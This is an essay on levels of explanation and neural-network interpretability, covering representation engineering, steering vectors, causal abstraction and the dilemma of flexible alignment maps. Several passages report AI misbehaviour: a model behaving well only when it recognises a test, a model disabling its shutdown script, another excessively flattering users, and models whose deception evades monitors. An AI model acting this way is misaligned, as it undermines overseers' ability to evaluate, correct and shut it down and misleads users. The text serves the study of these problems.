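In "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, somebody could calculate every possible path of the particles in the peg and find that none takes it through the round hole. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. A good explanation needs only the facts that the peg and board are rigid and that the peg is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. Unlike the calculation, which covers only one peg, this explanation also applies to pegs of steel or glass.

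Jerry Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) argues that the laws of a higher-level science may have no useful translation into physics, because many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level state. This is called multiple realisation. For example, economists say that bad money drives out good, but money can be coins, shells or entries in a ledger. Every payment is a physical event, but physics has no category that contains all these kinds of money and nothing else, so the law can't be usefully restated in physical terms. Similarly, two language models trained from different random starts have different weights, but they may decline the same request for the same reason.

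Stephen Yablo turned this line of thought into the requirement, called proportionality, that a cause should include what makes a difference to the effect and nothing more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "The triangle was scarlet" is too specific a cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "the triangle was coloured" is too vague, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. James Woodward puts the requirement in terms of interventions. The best variable to cite is one whose changes correspond to changes in the effect.

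The proportional explanation isn't always the higher-level one. If the trainer had rewarded the pigeon only for pecking at scarlet, "scarlet" would be the right explanation of its pecking. In networks too, somebody has to find out which differences affect the behaviour. If a model refuses exactly the requests it represents as harmful, a list of several thousand activations is too specific an explanation of a refusal. But if one odd phrase triggers the refusals, "the model judged the request harmful" is wrong.

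Robertson and Wilson report that most philosophers of explanation now accept that the best explanation need not lie at the fundamental level. Reductionists can accept this too. They reply that the peg's rigidity itself needs explaining, and that the bonds between its particles explain it. The particles also explain when the rule fails. A wax peg obeys Putnam's rule on a cold day, but on a hot day someone can push it through the round hole. We can't predict the temperature at which this happens from the descriptions "rigid" and "square".

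Putnam's explanation shows why the peg doesn't fit, and the reductionist's shows why the peg is rigid and how long it will stay rigid, so the two don't compete. Robertson and Wilson cite Robert Batterman, who calls the stark choice between top-down and bottom-up explanation a false dichotomy. With neural networks, however, people badly want to know why a behaviour is stable and how long it will stay so, because they deploy models in untested conditions.

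### A chip with nothing hidden

Researchers studying a brain or a trained network have to discover the higher-level variables, whereas Putnam could take the shape of the peg for granted. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the standard tools of neuroscience can do this. They applied the tools to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. The simulation gave the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors at every moment, and they treated three video games as the chip's "behaviours".

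In one analysis, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn, as in a brain lesion study. Roughly 1,560 of the lesions stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. The few hundred others affected some games and not others. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, and the transistors carry out generic steps that the program needs, such as adding two bits, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

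The other analyses also gave results that looked strikingly like published neuroscience but didn't show how the chip works. Some transistors were "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in producing it. A search for the main patterns in the chip's activity found the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which are real but reveal little about how the chip computes. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) also lists spike statistics, frequency analysis and Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another.

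A 6502 holds numbers in registers, combines them in an arithmetic unit, and follows instructions that a decoder turns into control signals. The number in a register depends on which of its eight wires are on. The numbers 1 and 128 each switch on one wire, so the average activity of the wires is the same for both. Averages and correlations discard the variables that the chip's rules operate on. The games were also a poor choice of behaviour to study, because no part of the chip is dedicated to playing them.

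This suggests the objection that better-chosen methods would have revealed more about the chip. The researchers could have run a short program that only adds two numbers, changed one bit at a time, and traced its effects. Lesions would then have shown which transistors were needed for adding and which for moving data. The objection is fair, so the study counts against certain analyses rather than against taking systems apart. But researchers have to suspect that the chip adds before they can write a program to test addition, so the better experiment starts with a hypothesis about the higher level.

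*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) concludes that researchers should first try their methods on fully known systems. This is harder for trained networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) observes that nobody designed their weights, so there is usually no right answer to check a method against.

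### Reading and steering a direction

The best-known attempt to find higher-level variables in language models, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), borrowed openly from neuroscience. It contrasted the "Sherringtonian" view, that cognition comes from connections between individual neurons, with the "Hopfieldian" view, that it comes from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The paper associated circuit research with the first view and adopted the second, citing Anderson's "More Is Different" in support.

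Their method compares a model's activations under contrasting prompts. To study honesty, for example, one can give the model the same question and answer twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations at the same layer and token in the two runs, the difference

$$d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$$

removes much of what the runs have in common, such as the topic of the question. Zou and colleagues collected such differences from between 5 and 128 examples. They flipped the sign of every other one and used principal component analysis to find the direction $v$ along which they varied most. The analysis subtracts the average before it looks for variation, so without the flips it would discard whatever all the differences shared. The result is a "reading vector". Reading a new activation $h$ along it, as in the toy example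 of superposition, gives a score, $h \cdot v$, for how strongly the concept is present.

For a concept such as truthfulness, the method instead compares statements that vary in truthfulness, with a prompt that asks the model to consider how truthful they are. Zou and colleagues tested the resulting direction on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared the standard test, which picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, with asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words and with reading each answer's truthfulness from the direction. Each range in the last column covers results from three different sets of examples used to find the direction.

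| Llama 2 chat model | Standard test | Asking for a rating | Reading the direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

A gain of 28 points from a few dozen examples is impressive. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and that many of their wrong answers are dishonest. The first conclusion is better supported, because a model may rank a popular myth highly without any intent to deceive, simply because myths often follow such questions in its training text. Asking the model for a rating also produces about half the average gain, without examining its internals. And an accurate reading doesn't show that the model uses the direction, a danger Olah illustrated with his dog-head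 probe.

Zou and colleagues accept that reading alone shows only a correlation. They propose stimulating the direction, removing it, and removing it and then putting it back. The arithmetic is simple. If $v$ has length 1, their three basic operations change the score as follows:

| Operation | New activation | A score of 2 becomes | A score of −2 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the direction | $h + v$ | 3 | −1 |
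| Amplify what is there | $h + \mathrm{sign}(h \cdot v)\,v$ | 3 | −3 |
| Remove the direction | $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ | 0 | 0 |

A reading vector pushes activations in the same direction whatever the input. Zou and colleagues found that a "contrast vector" works considerably better. It is the difference between the activations from two runs on the current input, so it fits that input but takes extra computation each time. To avoid that extra computation, they also trained small additions to the weights that imitate the vector's effect. They report that steering towards honesty improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 points over the unmodified model.

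Later researchers have kept the basic method. Contrastive activation addition averages the activation differences between paired examples and adds the result to the residual stream. "Persona Vectors" (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) uses similar directions to monitor and control character traits. None of these methods requires knowing which circuits write or read the direction.

### The case for giving up on mechanisms

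Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, thinks its success shows that researchers should focus on the higher level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the mechanistic programme is based on a mistake about what kind of thing a neural network is. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for more mechanistic research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

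Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. People may be unable to explain even their own decisions, such as why they picked one of two equally good parking spaces. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a network's reasoning consists of steps a human could grasp.

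They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas a paragraph is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation will tend to omit edge cases, which are also where a model is most likely to do something dangerous.

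Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and would cut its funding. They cite several past results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, but some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern did not hold in another dataset. A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components involved in answering multiple-choice questions, but they explained less when the format of the questions changed slightly.

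The argument about size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but not against a short explanation of one behaviour, which is what circuit researchers usually offer. It also applies to representation engineering, since a direction for honesty is a list of a few thousand numbers and leaves out nearly everything in the model, including edge cases. The field's record is a stronger objection, though saliency maps are a weak example because they highlight parts of the input and don't describe a mechanism.

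Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep working after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves. But the removed layers may have contributed to the model's output, with other layers compensating for their loss, as happens when attention heads are ablated. A mechanistic account also describes how the parts are organised. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because mechanistic researchers need not treat the smallest parts as the most real.

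Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a more optimistic reply. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than cells, which biologists continue to study. He credits interpretability with several improvements to models, including better designs that followed the discovery of induction heads. He concedes a good deal on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it through further training and changes to its instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits.

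### Judging the work by tasks

Some researchers who had spent years on mechanisms also changed course. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now judges research by whether it helps with tasks that have measurable results. A researcher picks a real goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested, then finds a "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first.

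The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found none. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this "evaluation awareness". When they subtracted it from the activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. This made the tests informative again, although the researchers understood little of what was going on inside the model.

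In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, and found that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

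Google DeepMind's researchers also cite their own experience as a warning. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. Nobody knew how useful a given improvement in that score was. The researchers say they learned far more once they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were mixed. They still value autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

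Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind are pessimistic about full reverse-engineering. Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda in 2025 and reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version is "probably dead". But the DeepMind team's claim is that researchers fool themselves without objective tests, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott claim that the useful regularities in networks lie at a higher level. A circuit that reliably exposed deception would therefore count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, while the DeepMind team would simply adopt it. The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't ask anyone to stop working on it.

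### What the ambitious researchers reply

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His main argument is that someone who fixes a program by switching settings until it runs, without knowing why the fix works, can't tell which later change will break it again. Understanding the fault makes it possible to foresee this, or at least notice the danger. Gao thinks such understanding is worth more than a quick result because future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones.

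He also argues that ambitious work can be tested objectively. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance drops. On the strictest such tests, he says, every existing method scores exactly zero, so there is plenty of room for measurable progress. The 2022 account of the circuit that completes the sentence about Priya and Tom involved over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because his team trained new models with very few connections, while the older study examined an existing model.

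A commenter on Gao's post doubted that "full understanding" of a large model is a coherent goal. No person can keep all of the model's detail in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If "full understanding" therefore means well-supported but fallible answers, it begins to resemble the pragmatic approach. Another commenter defended Gao on different grounds, arguing that when developers use a simple signal to select or train models, they encourage models whose bad behaviour doesn't trigger it. A deeper account might be harder to evade and would help people find out what had gone wrong.

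Another objection is that demanding visible usefulness discourages the most important discoveries. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. The DeepMind team recommends short periods of free exploration, aiming for two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. This only partly answers the objection, because a theory like Darwin's takes much longer than that to develop.

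### Variables that stop working

Gao's worry applies especially to directions found from contrasting prompts, because the procedure finds whatever differs between the two sets. If one set tells the model to lie, the direction may track lying, the instruction to lie, or the tone of a character who lies. All three occur together in the examples, so the readings are equally accurate whichever one the direction tracks. But a model can also deceive without being instructed to, and a direction that tracks the instruction would miss this. The DeepMind team imagines a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

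Tests of steering show similar problems on a smaller scale. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality with Llama 2-7B-Chat, now an old model. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but on some questions it did nothing or pushed the model the wrong way. Braun also cites evidence that steering vectors transfer poorly when prompts change. He argues that steering is unreliable because a single straight direction approximates some behaviours badly.

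Researchers can check for some warning signs before they steer. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the direction clearly separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. But both measurements come from the examples used to build the vector, so they can't show that two things that always occurred together in those examples now occur separately in a new situation.

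Even the success with Sonnet 4.5 depended on choosing the right vector. Several others also appeared to remove evaluation awareness, because the model stopped saying that it was being tested, but they did not bring out the hidden misbehaviour. A vector could also cause bad behaviour as a side effect instead of revealing it.

Circuits don't automatically solve this, because researchers also label them from familiar examples. The Chinchilla components were a lower-level finding, and they too explained less after a small change of format. The essay *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that only coarse models have a realistic chance of predicting well in new conditions, provided that they cover a limited range of behaviour. Putnam's rule about the peg is such a model, and people can rely on it because they know when it fails, for example when a wax peg melts. Nobody yet knows the equivalent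 limits for "honesty" or "evaluation awareness" in a language model.

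## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

A proposed algorithm lists the intermediate variables a network computes and gives a rule for each. It therefore specifies more than a direction for a variable such as honesty, which doesn't show how the network computes that variable or what it does with it afterwards. The algorithm also predicts what will happen when researchers change one of its variables inside the network, and they can check that prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of this check, to determine when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of what happens inside a network.

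### When an algorithm matches a network

The theory treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. In the low-level model $L$, the variables are neurons and the mechanisms are weighted sums. In the high-level model $H$, the variables are the steps of the algorithm. An intervention on either model replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value.

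An alignment between the two models assigns to each high-level variable $X$ a set $\Pi_X$ of low-level variables and a function $\pi_X$ that maps the activations of that set to a value of $X$. The sets do not overlap, and neurons with no counterpart in the algorithm go into a leftover set.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with a tiny hand-built network. The network takes two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. One neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and another $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the first pair. Both neurons are zero if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The alignment assigns these two neurons to the variable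 "the first pair matches", which is true when their activations are equal, and puts the four neurons in the next layer into the leftover set.

Applying all the functions $\pi_X$ together gives a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The alignment also determines a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

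$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. $\mathrm{Run}$ stands for the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. The two must agree.

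The equation resembles the test for a good coarse-graining, in which summarising before a step gives the same result as summarising after it. It is more demanding because it must also hold after an intervention sets variables to values they would not otherwise have had. The alignment specifies where in the network each high-level variable is. Agreement under interventions doesn't show this by itself, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes.

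### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and somebody proposes that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. To test this, we choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). We run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold $S$. Then we run it on the base, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones. In the algorithm, this swap changes $S$ from 3 to 9 and leaves $z$ at 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Without the swap, the base gives 6 and the source gives 15.

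This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention. The new activations come from a real run, so the algorithm determines which value of $S$ they should represent, whereas arbitrary activations might not correspond to any value of $S$.

A single success is weak evidence, and the swap above is especially weak. Each number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so copying any two of them adds 6. An output of 12 would fit a network that adds $y$ and $z$ first just as well. A source of (4, 6, 10) separates the possibilities:

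| What the swapped activations really hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 16 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a set $D$ of pairs with base $b$ and source $s$,

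$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\,L_{\mathrm{swap}(s)}(b) = H_{\mathrm{swap}(s)}(b)\,\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not.

### Finding a variable that many neurons share

Trained networks rarely keep a variable such as $S$ in neurons of its own. Suppose that two neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = 0.6\,S - 0.8\,z, \qquad n_2 = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,z,$$

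and that the network computes its output as $1.4\,n_2 - 0.2\,n_1$, which works out at exactly $S + z$. This network does use $S$, but swapping either neuron fails to show it.

| What we copy from source (4, 5, 6) into base (1, 2, 3) | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.76 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.6 | 10.8 | 15.24 |
| The position along direction (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 9 | 12 |

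The last swap succeeds because it changes $S$ and leaves $z$ alone. In effect, we rotate the axes until one of them lines up with $S$, swap the value on that axis, and rotate back. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are the directions to be swapped, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new activations are

$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source.

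Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for $R$. Researchers choose a layer and the number of directions, then make many swaps and compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to bring the two closer, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the accuracy on a separate set of pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a search over sets of neurons found no alignment between the three-step algorithm and a trained network that solved the matching-pairs task, but a rotation revealed one.

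Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied DAS to the addition example. They trained GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, a task with 1,000 possible inputs. At each layer, the residual stream for the six tokens of a sum contains 4,608 numbers, and the researchers searched for the variable in a 256-dimensional subspace.

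Up to layer 4, $x$, $y$ and $z$ could be found separately, so the model had apparently not begun to add. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be found. In between, $x + y$ fitted only partially, but better than $y + z$ or $x + z$, probably because the model reads from left to right and can use $x$ but not $z$ when it processes $y$. The network seems to move from separate numbers to a total gradually, and at different layers for different inputs.

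The hypothesis that the variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything. This score doesn't show how the network adds, because a swap that copies everything from the source that affects the answer will make the network give the source's answer, whatever method it uses. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model, because it leaves the whole computation a black box.

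### Partial success

Exact agreement is rare, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. Researchers choose a distribution over interventions, a measure of similarity between the network's translated state and the algorithm's state, and a way to combine the similarity scores. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that compares only outputs and averages the scores.

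The average accuracy is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that correctly predicts the results of 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading, and either is possible. If a network computes $x + y$ first on 84% of inputs, and swaps succeed only when both inputs are in that group, the accuracy will be about 70% (0.84 × 0.84). But a network that never computes $x + y$ could also reach 70% if its actual method gave the same outputs often enough.

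Their solution is to let different algorithms apply to different inputs. In one example, the network computes $x + y$ first when $x$ is at most 3, computes $y + z$ first when $x$ is between 4 and 6, and computes the total directly when $x$ is larger. Such a combined causal model contains the variables of all its algorithms, but each input activates the variables of only one.

To decide which inputs go with which algorithm, the researchers test every pair of inputs twice, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. For each algorithm, they draw a graph that joins every pair with a line weighted 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the swaps succeeded. They then collect the inputs with the most successes until adding another would push the group's average below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure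 with the remaining inputs. Any inputs that no algorithm can explain go to the trivial model.

Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis's faithfulness by its interchange intervention accuracy and its strength by the share of inputs it explains without resorting to the trivial model. There is a trade-off between the two. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while claiming that the network always computes $x + y$ first gives full strength but many failed swaps.

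They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with the threshold at 100%, no single algorithm in one comparison covered more than half of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, while each of its parts covered less than half. When they lowered the threshold to 80%, every algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs. The 80% result is less impressive than it sounds, because the answer is always true or false and a random guess would be right half the time.

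For addition too, combinations did better only at thresholds of 90% or more. A combined model also has a drawback that the strength score doesn't measure. The procedure groups inputs by which swaps succeeded, so the inputs in a group don't have to share any property that a person could state. Without such a property, we can't tell which algorithm will apply to an input outside the original 1,000.

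### A map flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a rotation because many researchers believe that networks represent variables as directions, but the definition of abstraction allows any reversible map $\phi$, however complicated. We could apply $\phi$ to the activations, swap a value among the transformed coordinates, and then apply the inverse of $\phi$ to get back to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if we allow every such map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

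| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
| --- | --- |
| The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are | It leaves unused patterns of activations |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer | The map can recover the input from the activations |
| At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output | The map can obtain whatever output the algorithm predicts |
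| The algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each | The map has room for the algorithm's variables and a record of the input |
| The network solves the task | The network must agree with the algorithm when nobody intervenes |

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

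The adding network shows how the proof works. Take a layer that contains $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately and has not added any of them. On the base input, a flexible map can recover (1, 2, 3) from the activations, compute 1 + 2, write the result, 3, into a coordinate labelled $S$, and record the input in the other coordinates. The swap replaces this 3 with 9. No input produces $S = 9$ with a record of (1, 2, 3), so the inverse map can send this combination to any pattern of activations that is still free, including one from which the network will output 12. The swap then gives the predicted output even though the map did the addition.

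Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers could find such maps by training. They used a three-layer network that solved the matching-pairs task over 99% of the time. With rotations, swap accuracy for the two algorithms that compare pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With a reversible neural network as the map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the variables were. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

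Their language-model experiment used sentences like the one about Priya and Tom. In the proposed algorithm, a single variable records the order of the names, which is ABBA in "Priya and Tom … Tom gave a bag to" and ABAB in "Priya and Tom … Priya gave a bag to". The algorithm picks the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB, so replacing the variable's value in the ABBA sentence with its value from an ABAB sentence should change the answer from "Priya" to "Tom".

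The researchers tested this on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, which have public snapshots from throughout their training. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. After training, these maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, though less accurately, even though those models never learned to complete the sentences. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy at every step, and also before training began. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

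A search can still fail despite the theorem. One of the algorithms for the matching-pairs task, which simply copies the first object into a variable, scored around 50% under every map, apparently because the trained maps were not powerful enough. Still, a perfect score is possible on a random network, so a perfect score alone doesn't show what a network has learned.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, success is guaranteed in principle and they learn nothing from it. This problem is separate from the finding that several algorithms can fit one network under standard criteria, because when any map is allowed, the right algorithm and a wrong one can both fit perfectly even if the network can't do the task.

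Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument decades ago against theories on which a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's. Such mappings, they said, are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's objection, since it applies even when the mapping respects causes and interventions.

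### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps and argue that the restriction is reasonable. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have developed non-linear "onion" representations, in which the direction of a vector encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position.

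Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender. It then imagines adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. For example, the neuron could be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", while a second coordinate controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Both nouns are singular, so both start at −0.5 on the second coordinate.

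| Run | Gender | Verb number | Next word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after a swap along the diagonal between the two axes | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The model never uses gender here, but the diagonal direction converts a difference in gender into a change that influences the verb. The swap therefore succeeds, which makes it look as if the model uses "woman" to choose a plural verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and prove that invertible linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

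They found the gender-to-verb feature in a real model, Pythia 1B, but no researcher would have believed in it. Their more worrying example is a variable that a respected benchmark had proposed for two-digit addition, which records whether the units carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry and gives 91, so swapping in the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should lower the answer to 81. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of such sums. A slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two coordinates, produced swaps that worked well on new examples.

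The researchers then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. The model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before the deletion and an average of 99.12% after they deleted random subspaces of the same size. The model therefore barely needed the subspace to add, although other components may have compensated for the loss. Inside the subspace, the direction that separated carries from non-carries was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the corresponding directions for genuine subject-verb agreement overlapped. The model may represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

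### Testing on new inputs

The maps in the theorem's proof are an extreme form of overfitting. Each is built with complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, and it isn't guaranteed to work on any others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this with the name sentences by training the flexible map on one set of names and testing it on another, and it failed on the new names. If the map had found a variable for the order of the names, it should have worked for any names the model could handle.

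Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer to the theorem on this point. They accept that a network carries out an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map gives the right control over it, and they doubt that more could be required for a single, fully specified behaviour. But people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not tried, and an explanation is good to the extent that it helps predict what will happen in those cases.

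Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs match when the pairs consist of shapes and faces. If she has learned the general three-step algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. Similarly, a network that has learned to check whether a price lies between two limits should also handle a new currency. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a similar task.

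The result of a test on new inputs depends heavily on how much they differ from the training examples. The flexible maps in the earlier experiments did well on held-out examples from the same source as the training examples, and failed only when the names changed. The carry feature in Llama also passed a test on held-out sums. Fresh examples of the same kind can reveal that a map has memorised its training pairs, but not that it relies on a real regularity the model doesn't use. Deleting the proposed subspace, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did, tests for the second problem more directly.

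### Charging for complexity

Researchers could penalise complicated maps rather than ban them. The Pythia results suggest that this penalty would reflect a real property of the network. At the start of training, only the deeper maps fitted the name algorithm perfectly. Later, two-layer maps and then one-layer maps did too, presumably because the network was now doing computation that the map previously had to do.

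The same problem arose earlier with probes, as in Olah's dog-head example. Researchers proposed remedies such as checking how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length, the number of bits needed to specify the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers working on probes never agreed on an answer.

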